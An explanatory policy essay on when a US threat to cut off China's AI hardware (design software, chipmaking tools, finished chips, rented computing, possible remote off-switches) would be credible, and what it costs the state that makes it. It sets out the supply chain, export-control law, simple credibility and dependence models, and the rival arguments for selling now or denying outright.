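# Threatening to cut off a rival's AI hardware: when the threat is believable and what it costs the state that makes it

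## What cutting off AI hardware means and how a state would do it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, and a handful of countries supply nearly all the advanced ones. American firms design most of them and a Taiwanese firm manufactures them, using machines and memory from the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state at the centre of this network can refuse to supply a rival, or threaten to. A cut-off stops all supply of AI hardware, which here means the chips, the machines that make them, the software used to design them, and the computing power that the rival's firms rent from data centres abroad.

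In the main case, the United States is the issuing state, meaning the one that makes the threat, and China is the rival. Writers on sanctions call them the sender and the target. Washington has restricted sales of AI hardware to China since October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the limits several times, but it has never stopped all sales. China has similar control over the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, and can make the same kind of threat against the United States.

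A cut-off hurts the rival because the rival buys a lot of AI hardware, but those purchases are also income for the threatening state's own firms. If carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatening state, the rival has good reason to think that state will never do it.

### The supply chain, and how soon each stop would hurt

A cutoff near the start of the supply chain takes longer to hurt the rival because it only reduces future chips, while one near the end takes away computing power that the rival's firms are using or were about to use.

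Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out and check the tens of billions of transistors on a chip. TrendForce, a market research firm, put the American companies Synopsys and Cadence at 31% and 30% of the world market in 2024, and Germany's Siemens at 13%. The three together hold more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using industry data from about 2021, gives the United States alone 96% of this software. That figure is hard to reconcile with the later shares, but by either measure Chinese chip designers depend on foreign suppliers.

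Washington has already tried cutting off chip design software. In late May 2025 it reportedly told the three firms to halt sales to China unless they had a licence, and by early July it had lifted the order. Synopsys told employees it expected to restore full service to Chinese customers within three business days. A supplier can therefore turn access off and on quickly. The harm builds more slowly, because chips already designed stay in production and the loss falls on the next generation. Smugglers could also very likely take design programs across a border unnoticed, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

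ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the chipmaking tools that print the finest circuit patterns. Each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a research group on the Chinese economy. Immersion scanners, the next most advanced machines, use deep ultraviolet light; by Lin's figures, ASML makes 91% of them and Japan's Nikon makes the rest. The older deep ultraviolet machines matter too, because SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, reportedly used them to produce the seven-nanometre chips in Huawei's phones.

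Other steps in chipmaking have as few suppliers as lithography. Two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, make all the electrochemical coating tools in Lin's data and 91% of the plasma deposition tools, which lay thin films on the silicon. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, make 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist. Each of these tools is a chokepoint, meaning an input that one state or a close group of allies controls and that a buyer cannot soon replace. One aim of the American controls of 2022 was to keep Western components away from Chinese firms that want to build their own chipmaking machines.

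A ban on new chipmaking machines would probably take longest to hurt the rival, because existing factories would keep running and the rival would lose only the capacity it would have added over the following years. A ban on servicing would hurt earlier, because it takes away the repairs, software updates and training that keep installed machines going. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from selling or servicing machines in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of the firm's sales at risk. Machines are also the easiest item to police, because makers build them in small lots, they are heavy, and a buyer who smuggled one in would still struggle to install and maintain it.

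Most AI chip companies own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI, a research group, estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced production. In Epoch AI's model of the leading American chips, the foundry makes the logic die, the part that computes, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging, which joins the die to its memory, happens about eight weeks before shipment. A Chinese customer with the same production times would keep receiving chips for about four months if TSMC refused it new wafers but finished those already in production. If packaging stopped too, the customer would keep receiving chips for about two months.

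This assumes that the foundry knows who its customers are. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get about 2 million chiplets from TSMC for its Ascend AI processors. Each of the newer Ascend 910C processors uses two chiplets, so that is enough for about a million processors. TSMC halted production for the shell companies as soon as it discovered the deception, but it had already made the chiplets.

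AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die. MacroPolo lists only three makers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A chip firm with no memory in stock would run out of finished products after about eight weeks, but chip firms keep stocks. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI. New US controls then closed off that market, so the shipments look like stockpiling. Threats are more vulnerable to stockpiling than surprise measures are, because they give the rival notice.

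The American position is strongest in finished AI chips. Nvidia and AMD sell them, while Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centres. In 2025 these four firms took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and more than 90% of the main type of advanced packaging. A halt to deliveries takes effect the same day, but the chips the rival already owns, its installed base, keep working. The rival's computing power therefore stays level or grows more slowly.

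Chips are small and factories make them by the million, so some will get past a cutoff. In one case from 2024, three men allegedly deceived Dell and Supermicro into selling them $390 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia chips, which then went to Malaysia. Smuggling is one form of substitution. Others are using domestic chips, buying chips from third countries and getting more work out of existing hardware.

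Rented computing is the quickest to lose, because the customer owns none of the hardware and loses access the day the operator closes the account. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology firms. Washington's difficulty is forcing the operator to act, since it may be a foreign company on foreign soil.

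### The legal tools

The United States could do most of this without a new law. Its basic tool is the export licence. A firm that wants to ship a controlled item applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Those powers cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. The act also lets the bureau issue rules without first proposing them and waiting for comments, as agencies usually must. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed the terms for AI chips, took effect on 15 January, the day it was published.

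The effect of a licence requirement depends largely on how the office reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application individually. To cut off a rival this way, a state would extend the licence requirement to items that can still be exported without one, apply the presumption of denial to every item, and revoke existing licences.

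The Entity List names foreign firms and other bodies to which exporters may not ship without a licence, even where a neighbouring firm could buy the same product freely. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from US technology in 2019, and the second blacklisted dozens more Chinese entities in March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also use the list as a punishment. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing, foreigners who help to evade the controls risk being added to the list. A listed firm can get around the restrictions by buying through a company with a new name, as Huawei did with shell companies.

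Most of the hardware never crosses the American border, so neither tool would achieve much if American jurisdiction ended there. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by extending US export controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology. For example, if TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan for a customer in Shenzhen, Washington can demand a licence even if no part of the chip has ever been in the United States, because the designers probably used American software and the factory certainly used American deposition tools. Given the market shares above, the same reasoning covers practically every advanced chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, confirms that the version of the rule for advanced chips still applies to destinations worldwide.

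A total cut-off is partly a decision for allied governments, each of which has its own losses to weigh. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each have a say over firms on their own territory, and they adopted controls like the American ones only after what CSIS calls a major diplomatic effort. The MATCH Act would require them to copy US limits on chipmaking equipment for China or face American controls on their own tools. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He has reason to object, since China will probably provide about 20% of the Dutch firm ASML's revenue in 2026.

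As of December 2026, an American firm may sell China chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, subject to case-by-case review. A chip's total processing performance, which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it handles, must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait and that shipments to China will be no more than half of its US sales of the same product. Licence applications for stronger chips face a presumption of denial. Congress is close to replacing that presumption with a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell, the next generation of chips, through the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

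Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but has since stopped shipping them, and Beijing has been holding back imports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China still buys older chipmaking machines, servicing for them, and design software. A threat made this month would therefore mainly put those goods and services at risk, along with any rented computing that the November rule still allows. It would affect very little direct trade in AI chips.

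### Denial, threats and remote disabling

Denial means withholding hardware to keep the rival weaker, whatever the rival does. The October 2022 controls are the standard example. CSIS lists their aims as impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing, and keeping China from designing and making its own high-end chips or building its own chipmaking machines. None of these aims is a demand that Beijing could meet to get the chips back.

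Unlike denial, a threat comes with a demand and a promise to keep supplying the rival if it complies. Denial succeeds as long as the rival doesn't get the hardware, whereas a threat works best when the state never has to carry it out. Denial also leaves a state with less to threaten, because it cannot threaten to withhold hardware it has already stopped selling.

Some measures are hard to classify as either a threat or denial. A state can stop supply and then offer to resume it in return for a concession, which is much closer to a threat than to denial. The software stop of 2025 seems to be an example, since Washington lifted it while both governments were trying to calm a trade dispute.

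A remote off switch built into the chips would differ from a cut-off because it could disable chips already in use, which a cut-off leaves running.

### When a threat works

A threat to cut off a rival's AI hardware works only if two conditions hold. First, the rival must lose more from the cut-off than from giving way, or it will accept the cut-off. Second, the issuing state must do better by carrying out the threat than by backing down, or the rival will expect it to back down. A threat that meets the second condition is a credible threat. The issuing state's self-harm, which includes lost sales and damage from the rival's retaliation, makes that condition harder to meet.

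A hypothetical example shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the rival would lose 60 units by giving way, and the issuing state would gain 30 by carrying out the threat rather than backing down, before subtracting the harm to itself. The issuing state might gain by weakening its rival and building a reputation for keeping its word. The losses from a cutoff depend on how much the two states trade.

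| Trade in AI hardware | Rival's loss from a cut-off | Issuing state's self-harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 | 40 | The rival does not believe the threat |
| Moderate | 70 | 20 | The threat works |
| Little | 50 | 5 | The rival believes the threat but accepts the cut-off |

With heavy trade, the rival would lose 100 if it were cut off and 60 if it gave way, so it would yield to a threat it believed. But the issuing state would lose 40 and gain 30 by carrying out the threat, which would leave it 10 worse off than if it had backed down. The rival can work this out too, so it has no reason to believe the threat. With moderate trade, the issuing state ends up 10 better off by carrying out the threat than by backing down, and the rival gives way because it would otherwise lose 70. With little trade, the issuing state would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat. The rival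 knows this but still doesn't give way, because it would rather lose 50 than 60.

The threat works only if the rival would lose more than 60 and the issuing state less than 30, so it cannot work at any level of trade unless the rival would lose more than twice as much as the issuing state. In the heavy-trade case the losses are 100 and 40, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, and the threat fails only because the issuing state's loss is too large. If both losses were 30% smaller, at 70 and 28, the threat would work. If the heavy-trade losses were 100 and 60, reducing both by the same proportion would not make the threat work.

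The example also assumes that the rival either believes the threat or doesn't, but a rival will more likely put a probability on the cut-off. If it goes by its average loss, with heavy trade it should give way once it thinks the chance is above 60%, because it would lose 60 by giving way and 100 in a cut-off. With moderate trade the chance has to be above about 86%. Heavy trade gives the rival less reason to believe the threat, but the threat can succeed even if the rival thinks a cut-off is less likely. This is one reason people who accept both conditions can still disagree about how much to sell.

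The most doubtful number is the fixed gain of 30. If much of that gain comes from weakening the rival, it should grow with the rival's loss. If it rose to 45 in the heavy-trade case, the threat would become credible, since 45 is more than 40. But a state that gains from weakening its rival has a motive to impose the cut-off even after the rival complies. The rival would then have little reason to comply, however much it feared the cut-off.

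## The case for selling now and keeping the cut-off in reserve

One argument for selling AI chips to China is that continued sales preserve the threat of a cut-off. The United States would keep supplying chips so that China's AI industry develops around American hardware, and would save the cut-off for a dispute serious enough to justify it. The aim is to increase China's dependence, meaning how much it would lose, and for how long, if supply stopped.

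### The argument from Nvidia's software

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has developed over nearly two decades. CUDA includes ready-made code for the calculations that AI systems need. A company that has built its systems on CUDA must rewrite much of its code to use another firm's chips, and its systems may then run more slowly.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, made this central to his case for selling to China. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang* reproduces, he said that half of all AI developers are in China. He compared Nvidia's position to that of x86 and Arm, two processor designs that are hard to displace because so much software depends on them. When Tesla came up, which sold cars in China without locking in its buyers, he answered, "We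 are not a car." He had made a similar case in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him calling it "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". By his account, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had by then fallen from 95% to zero.

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip with performance limited to satisfy US export rules. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the United States should sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). He described the H20 as America's fourth-best chip. According to Quartz, he also wanted to stay one step ahead of what China can build "so they keep buying our chips". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted Nvidia to take market share from Huawei (Lowe,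 *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025).

None of these remarks is a proposal for a cut-off. Huang listed these benefits: American technology leadership, developers who work with American tools, and AI models that run best on American hardware wherever they spread. Big Technology picked out this passage as the strongest part of the Patel interview. Nvidia also had an obvious commercial interest in the policy, and a seller that wants to keep a customer for decades has little reason to advertise that it might stop supplying them.

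Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, a newsletter essay by an opponent of the sales, tries to make the best case for them and explains how China's dependence on Nvidia could let Washington coerce Beijing. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent need the best tools they can get, so they will buy from Nvidia if they can. Those orders deprive Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers of revenue they could spend on research. Meanwhile, the buyers build their systems on CUDA. If Beijing then did something Washington strongly opposed, Washington could take the platform away, and "just the threat of cutting off access might be enough" to make Beijing more cooperative.

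The same essay rejects this case. Its writer had covered the industry for 25 years and had never seen a foreign company establish an unassailable position in China. Beijing was also trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before Nvidia mattered to it, so selling it Nvidia chips would not persuade it to stop. The sales might even help China reach that goal, because engineers use Nvidia's processors to design chips and plan how to print them.

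In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a compromise. The United States would sell China only chips slightly better than the best China can make in commercial quantities, and would hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. Chinese firms would still have a reason to buy American chips, and the committee expected this to prolong their dependence while limiting what they could do at the frontier of AI. But if the American chip is only slightly better, a buyer who has to replace it with a Chinese one loses little per chip. The threat would then depend on the number of chips withheld, and would work only while Chinese factories could not make enough of their own to fill the gap.

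### Pottinger's version: sell the chips, withhold the tools

A buyer who prefers American chips can still build factories to replace them. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a 2023 chapter, Matthew Pottinger proposed restricting China's access to the means of making chips while letting it buy most finished chips. Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, worried that China would win a dominant share of world chipmaking and then cut off democracies. He compared chips to oil, and said the goal was "to prevent China from becoming OPEC" while the oil kept flowing to China.

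He had reason to take the ambition seriously. A 2014 Chinese plan set a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025, and a later one set a target of 80% by 2030. By Pottinger's count, two Chinese subsidy programmes add up to about six times the $52 billion that Congress set aside for American chipmaking in 2022. He also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called for China to use the same strategy, by making foreign production chains more dependent on China to deter anyone who might cut off its supplies.

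Pottinger's controls would reach well below the most advanced technology. He wanted to stop exports of equipment for making 16 to 28 nanometre logic chips, which go into cars, weapons and consumer electronics. ASML could impose what he called a "soft ban" by moving buyers outside China to the front of the queue for deep ultraviolet machines. He also looked at the foreign parts in Chinese chipmaking tools. NAURA, China's largest maker of these tools, has bought components from the American firms MKS Instruments and Advanced Energy and from suppliers in Japan and Europe. Withholding parts such as power supplies and vacuum systems would slow China's attempt to replace foreign machines.

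The threat was meant to deter an attack on Taiwan. Pottinger doubted that chips would decide the matter, but he thought Xi would invade out of optimism, and would have less reason for it if China still depended on imported chips. Taiwan's factories would struggle to operate after even a quick Chinese victory, because they need Taiwanese staff and daily support from American and Japanese suppliers. Much of the chip supply would therefore stop even if Washington did nothing. The United States would already be bearing much of the loss, so refusing to sell China the remaining chips would do it less additional harm than a cut-off in peacetime.

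Pottinger acknowledges that under his plan American and allied firms would lose sales and chip technology might advance more slowly worldwide. He also says that export controls tend to delay a rival's progress more than prevent it. A ban on tools is itself a form of denial, and it would give Beijing a new reason to distrust the supply of chips. His chapter is about chips in general, and he would still have kept chips out of Chinese supercomputers and advanced military systems. Applying his plan to AI chips therefore means selling some of the hardware he considered most sensitive.

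### Power as the gap between having access and losing it

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formalizes the dependence argument. In its model, foreign firms buy inputs from a dominant state, called the hegemon. Every government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. Then, before production begins, the hegemon offers each foreign firm continued access to its inputs only if the firm does what it asks.

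A firm accepts the dominant state's demand if doing so leaves it at least as well off as losing the inputs would. Let V be the firm's profit with access, V° its profit without access, and T the cost of meeting the demand. The firm accepts when V − T ≥ V°, so the most the state can demand is V − V°, which measures its power over the firm. If a firm earns 100 with access and 60 without, the state can demand up to 40.

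The dominant state can widen the gap in two ways. It can offer better or cheaper inputs, which might raise the 100 to 110. It can also take customers away from the firm's other suppliers, which might lower the 60 to 50 if those suppliers need large sales to become efficient. Either change adds 10 to the dominant state's power. Lutnick wants Chinese developers to build on American technology, which is an example of the first method, and Sacks wants to take sales from Huawei, which is an example of the second. In the model, a dominant state does both, and pushes the world to rely on its products more than is efficient.

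The rival's government can anticipate this. If the dominant state is going to demand the full 40, the firm will be left with 60 whether it trades or not, so its government tries to raise the 60 rather than the 100. In the simplest version of the model, the home alternative improves as more domestic firms use it, so every purchase from abroad holds it back. The government's best policy is then to ban the foreign input completely and subsidise the domestic one. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark. In their general model, countries still move away from the dominant supplier but need not leave it altogether.

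Beijing behaved much like that government in September 2025, when its internet regulator banned Chinese companies from buying the H20. Saari (2025) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* that a Chinese company stays with Nvidia as long as the better performance and the trouble of switching outweigh the perceived danger of depending on it. The H20 had not changed since July, but Chinese officials had since heard Lutnick talk about addiction, which they found insulting and which recalled the Opium Wars. American legislators had also proposed tracking devices and possible off switches for exported chips. Saari argues that these statements raised the perceived danger enough to outweigh the reasons to stay. One episode cannot establish how much the statements mattered, since Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers.

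Something similar happened with the H200, a far more powerful chip. Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies but Beijing had withheld permission for large-scale imports, and that by November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The United States cannot make China dependent on its chips if Beijing blocks their import.

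Clayton and colleagues see self-restraint as a way to keep such a buyer. Suppose the dominant state could bind itself never to demand more than 10. The firm would keep 90 with access and 60 without, so its government would have a reason to let it buy. The dominant state would collect 10, whereas without the limit the buyer would leave and it would collect nothing. They prove that in their basic model a sufficiently modest limit leaves the dominant state better off than no limit.

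For AI chips, this might mean promising to use the cut-off only in response to, for example, an attack on Taiwan, and never in a quarrel over tariffs. The promise has to be as believable as the threat. Clayton and colleagues interpret the World Trade Organization and similar bodies as having made American restraint credible after the Second World War. No such body constrains American export licensing to the same degree, and Washington has changed the terms for China several times since 2022.

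The model also leaves out the main difficulty with cutting off China, which is that the state imposing the cut-off would suffer real harm itself. In the model's main version, the dominant state punishes a single firm that refuses its offer, and the firm is too small for its loss to matter to the state. The theory therefore explains how selling more raises the rival's loss from a cut-off, but it does not show that the state would be willing to carry out the threat.

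### Why the last few per cent of supply matter most

Selling a moderate amount would also give up much of the leverage, because power rises steeply as a supplier approaches full control. Suppose a supplier accounts for a share w of a country's spending on foreign AI chips. Let s measure how easily buyers switch between suppliers. At s = 5, a chip that becomes 1% more expensive than its competitors loses about 5% of its sales relative to theirs. If the supplier disappears, the effective price of foreign chips, meaning the cost of getting the same use out of what remains, rises by a factor of

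(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1)).

This expression comes from a standard way of averaging the prices of imperfect substitutes. The average weights each supplier by its share of spending, so removing a supplier with share w leaves 1 − w of the total, and the exponent converts that remainder back into a price. Clayton and colleagues give the same expression in different symbols.

| Share held by the supplier that disappears | Price factor if s = 5 | Price factor if s = 2 |
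|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 |

When s, the ease of switching suppliers, is 5, losing a supplier with 95% of the market raises the effective price by 111%, while losing one with 85% raises it by 61%. Those ten points account for nearly half of the damage. A fall in market share from 50% to 40% only reduces the price rise from 19% to 14%. The ease of switching matters even more than market share. If CUDA makes switching hard enough to bring s down to 2, losing a supplier with 95% of the market multiplies the effective price by 20, compared with about 2.1 when s is 5.

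Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in a 2026 magazine article for the International Monetary Fund, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, that a medium-sized economy can resist much of a dominant state's pressure if an alternative supplier has even 10% of the market. They think Russia, for example, suffered less from the financial sanctions of 2022 because it had built up its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014.

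A supplier has the most power when its control is nearly total, but that is also when the buyer gains the most from diversifying a little. The first customers Huawei gains do the most to weaken American leverage, which gives supporters of chip sales a reason to oppose even partial restrictions and Beijing a reason to pay for those customers.

The figures are only a rough guide to China's position, because the share w covers only foreign purchases and a country with its own chipmakers can fall back on them. Suppose China already spent half of its chip budget at home, and that Chinese and foreign chips were half as interchangeable as two foreign ones (s = 2.5), as the paper assumes. Losing a foreign supplier with 95% of imports would then raise the overall price by about 32%, compared with 111% if China made no chips itself. But the formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell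 more without raising their prices. AI chipmakers short of factory capacity and memory could not do that, so the real damage might be much greater. Clayton and colleagues estimated power from 2019 data on finance and broad groups of goods, and did not estimate it for AI chips.

### Chips keep running after they are sold

Chips last for years, but the formula treats them as something a country buys and uses up. Their durability is the basis of the main objection to the dependence argument. The Washington think tank CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) calls AI chips "more akin to generators than utility companies". A utility can stop supplying electricity at any time, but the maker of a generator has no control over it after selling it. The owner can run it for any purpose, connect it to other equipment and eventually replace it with another make.

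Suppose a rival has 100 units of computing power. Each year it retires 20, buys 50 from the issuing state and makes 20 at home, so its total grows by 50. After a cut-off it buys nothing, and its total stops growing because the 20 it makes only replace the 20 it retires.

| Years after the cut-off | Computing if trade continues | Computing after a cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
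| 1 | 150 | 100 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 250 | 100 | 60% |

The cut-off stops the rival's stock of hardware from growing but takes away nothing it already has. If the state carried out its threat at the start of a six-month war, the rival would end the war with 100 units instead of 125, a shortfall of a fifth. The rival could reduce that shortfall by retiring 10 old units a year instead of 20, which would let its stock keep growing by 10 a year. With a year's warning, it could also double its purchases from 50 to 100 and start the cut-off with 200 units instead of 150, which would delay the harm by a year.

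Supporters of the dependence argument can fairly reply that a rival that stands still in AI falls behind, because chips improve quickly and the state making the threat would keep growing. A 60% shortfall after three years might be intolerable to a government that expects those years to be decisive. The example does not refute this reply, but it suggests that a cut-off is better suited to a long dispute than to a crisis, and that the rival would have time to look for substitutes while the harm built up.

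CNAS also doubts that CUDA locks anyone in permanently. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia's chips and later moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind also moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's own. CNAS argues that if American companies switched for ordinary business reasons, Chinese companies under political pressure probably can too.

Huang disputed this when Patel raised it. He said a model made for Nvidia's chips runs worse on other hardware, and switching takes more time and energy than most developers want to spend. The American examples show that good engineers can move their software, but Anthropic and Google had plenty of good alternative chips to move it to, which Chinese developers may not have. Patel put Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of the H200's performance, though that estimate doesn't cover how fast Chinese production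 can make up the difference. As for "pulling the rug" from under CUDA, Washington could block updates and technical support, but the copies already installed in China would keep working.

Huang's defence of chip sales weakens the case for using them as leverage, which depends on China badly needing Nvidia's chips. He told Patel that China already had an enormous amount of computing power, that Huawei had shipped millions of chips, and that with abundant energy Chinese companies could simply connect more of the weaker ones. When Patel said that the Huawei chip was slower, Huang answered that they would use twice as many. If he is right, export controls achieve little, which is a good reason to sell. But a cut-off would also achieve little, so Beijing would have little reason to fear one.

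### Rented computing as leverage

Rented computing, unlike a chip, does resemble a utility. If the rival in the example rents 40 of its 100 units from data centres abroad, a cut-off would leave it with 60 on the first day. The chipmaker would lose little at first, because the operator has already paid for the hardware. Much of the immediate loss would fall on the data centre's owner.

The November 2026 rule gives Washington part of what it would need to carry out a cut-off. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China and has more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 570 chips if each is at the 21,000-unit limit for exports to China. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain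 a licence. They must also identify the end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), so officials would know which accounts to close.

This creates leverage if the government grants licences freely and keeps the power to revoke them, which would be close to CNAS's utility. Refusing the licences would be denial, and the rule's stated purpose is closer to that. The Commerce Department's licensing bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). The rule leaves some rental business in place by exempting the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

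A Chinese company that knew Washington could cut off its access to foreign data centres would probably use them for experiments and temporary peaks in demand, and keep its essential services on chips it owns. It could also rent from operators that use Chinese chips. Beijing could limit foreign rentals as it has limited H200 imports. These measures would be expensive and inconvenient for the rival, so some dependence would remain, especially while chips were scarce in China. But companies would first move the work that a cut-off would hurt most.

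A payment system is also a service that the supplier can withdraw overnight. Western governments had that power over Russia, and Russia spent the years after 2014 preparing for them to use it.

### Chips with an off switch

A remote off switch would solve the problem of the installed base more directly. If every chip the rival bought from now on had one, the rival would have 200 units after two years of normal trade, and the threatening state could shut down 100 of them at once. Chips sold before the change would be unaffected, so the leverage would take years to build.

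Some of the technology exists. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes a test in which a start-up programmed an Nvidia H100 to exchange signals with Google data centres and used the response times to locate it to within 500 kilometres. To counter smuggling and rogue actors, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that chips should switch themselves off, or limit what they can do, in unauthorised locations. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips and would let the government consider further mechanisms. Kellerman thinks that in a war Washington could plausibly order companies to disable chips remotely.

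China's engineers could isolate the chips on private networks, which would make them harder to locate and might block an instruction to shut down. They would also have a strong incentive to remove the off switch, though Kellerman thinks this would be extremely difficult. A simpler response would be to buy fewer American chips, and other countries might do the same. European governments already worry about American control over the software, maintenance and intelligence that their F-35 fighter jets need. An off switch in every AI chip would strengthen their case for building an independent supply, so the United States could lose sales in allied countries as well as in China.

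A secret switch would avoid these reactions for a while, but it would be useless as a threat because the rival would not know about it. Once Washington revealed the switch, it could use it against the chips already in place, but the rival would probably buy few more. Even a proposal can damage sales. After the tracking and off-switch bills appeared in May 2025, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia, which tried to persuade them that its chips had no back door. The ban on buying the H20 followed that September.

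## The case against holding the threat in reserve: deny now, or keep trade open

Two camps reject the plan to sell AI hardware to China now and threaten to cut it off later. One wants the United States to stop selling immediately, without asking for anything in return. The other wants it to keep selling most of the hardware and drop the idea of a cut-off, because customers who fear a cut-off will look for other suppliers.

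### Refuse the sale now

Supporters of denial point out that a chip keeps working after it is sold. In the earlier example, three years of trade raised the rival's computing power from 100 units to 250, and a later cut-off would take none of it away. To reach 250 without imports, the rival would have to make 70 units a year at home instead of 20.

In late 2025, the conservative think tank American Compass called for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to companies based in China in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. It estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 Ascend processors, and American firms' output at the equivalent of about 18 million of the better Ascend model. It argued that selling only to civilian buyers would not be safe, because the Chinese military can use what commercial labs develop. It also thought chip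 sales would repeat the approach of American and other Western firms that entered China hoping their technology would become the standard there, then lost the market to local competitors who had learned from them.

China's plans to replace foreign chips also predate the controls. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* (2023) cites more than $100 billion in chip subsidies that Beijing announced in 2014 and a 2015 industrial plan to replace imports in key industries. According to the paper, Beijing's strategy was to buy American AI chips for the time being while developing Chinese ones as fast as possible. Georgetown University researchers found that every AI chip purchase in 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 specified an American product.

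In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) describes the same double policy six years later. Beijing has told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, while ByteDance and Alibaba train their models on American chips in other countries. He argues that Beijing already assumes Washington could stop supply at any time, and that pausing the restrictions doesn't change this. Selling American chips to China therefore gives it more computing power without slowing its effort to replace them.

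A rival that expects a threat can also stockpile. Chinese companies ordered $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first quarter of 2025, just before Washington restricted them in April, and Chinese buyers took 70% of the deep ultraviolet machines that ASML sold in 2024. Ordinary demand may explain much of this buying, but the more sales a government allows while it holds a cut-off in reserve, the larger the stockpile can be.

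Denial does not depend on a credible threat. If Washington stops exporting chips, they don't arrive, even if Beijing thought Washington was bluffing. The state that cuts off the supply harms itself from the first day, but it never has to convince anyone beforehand that it would accept that harm.

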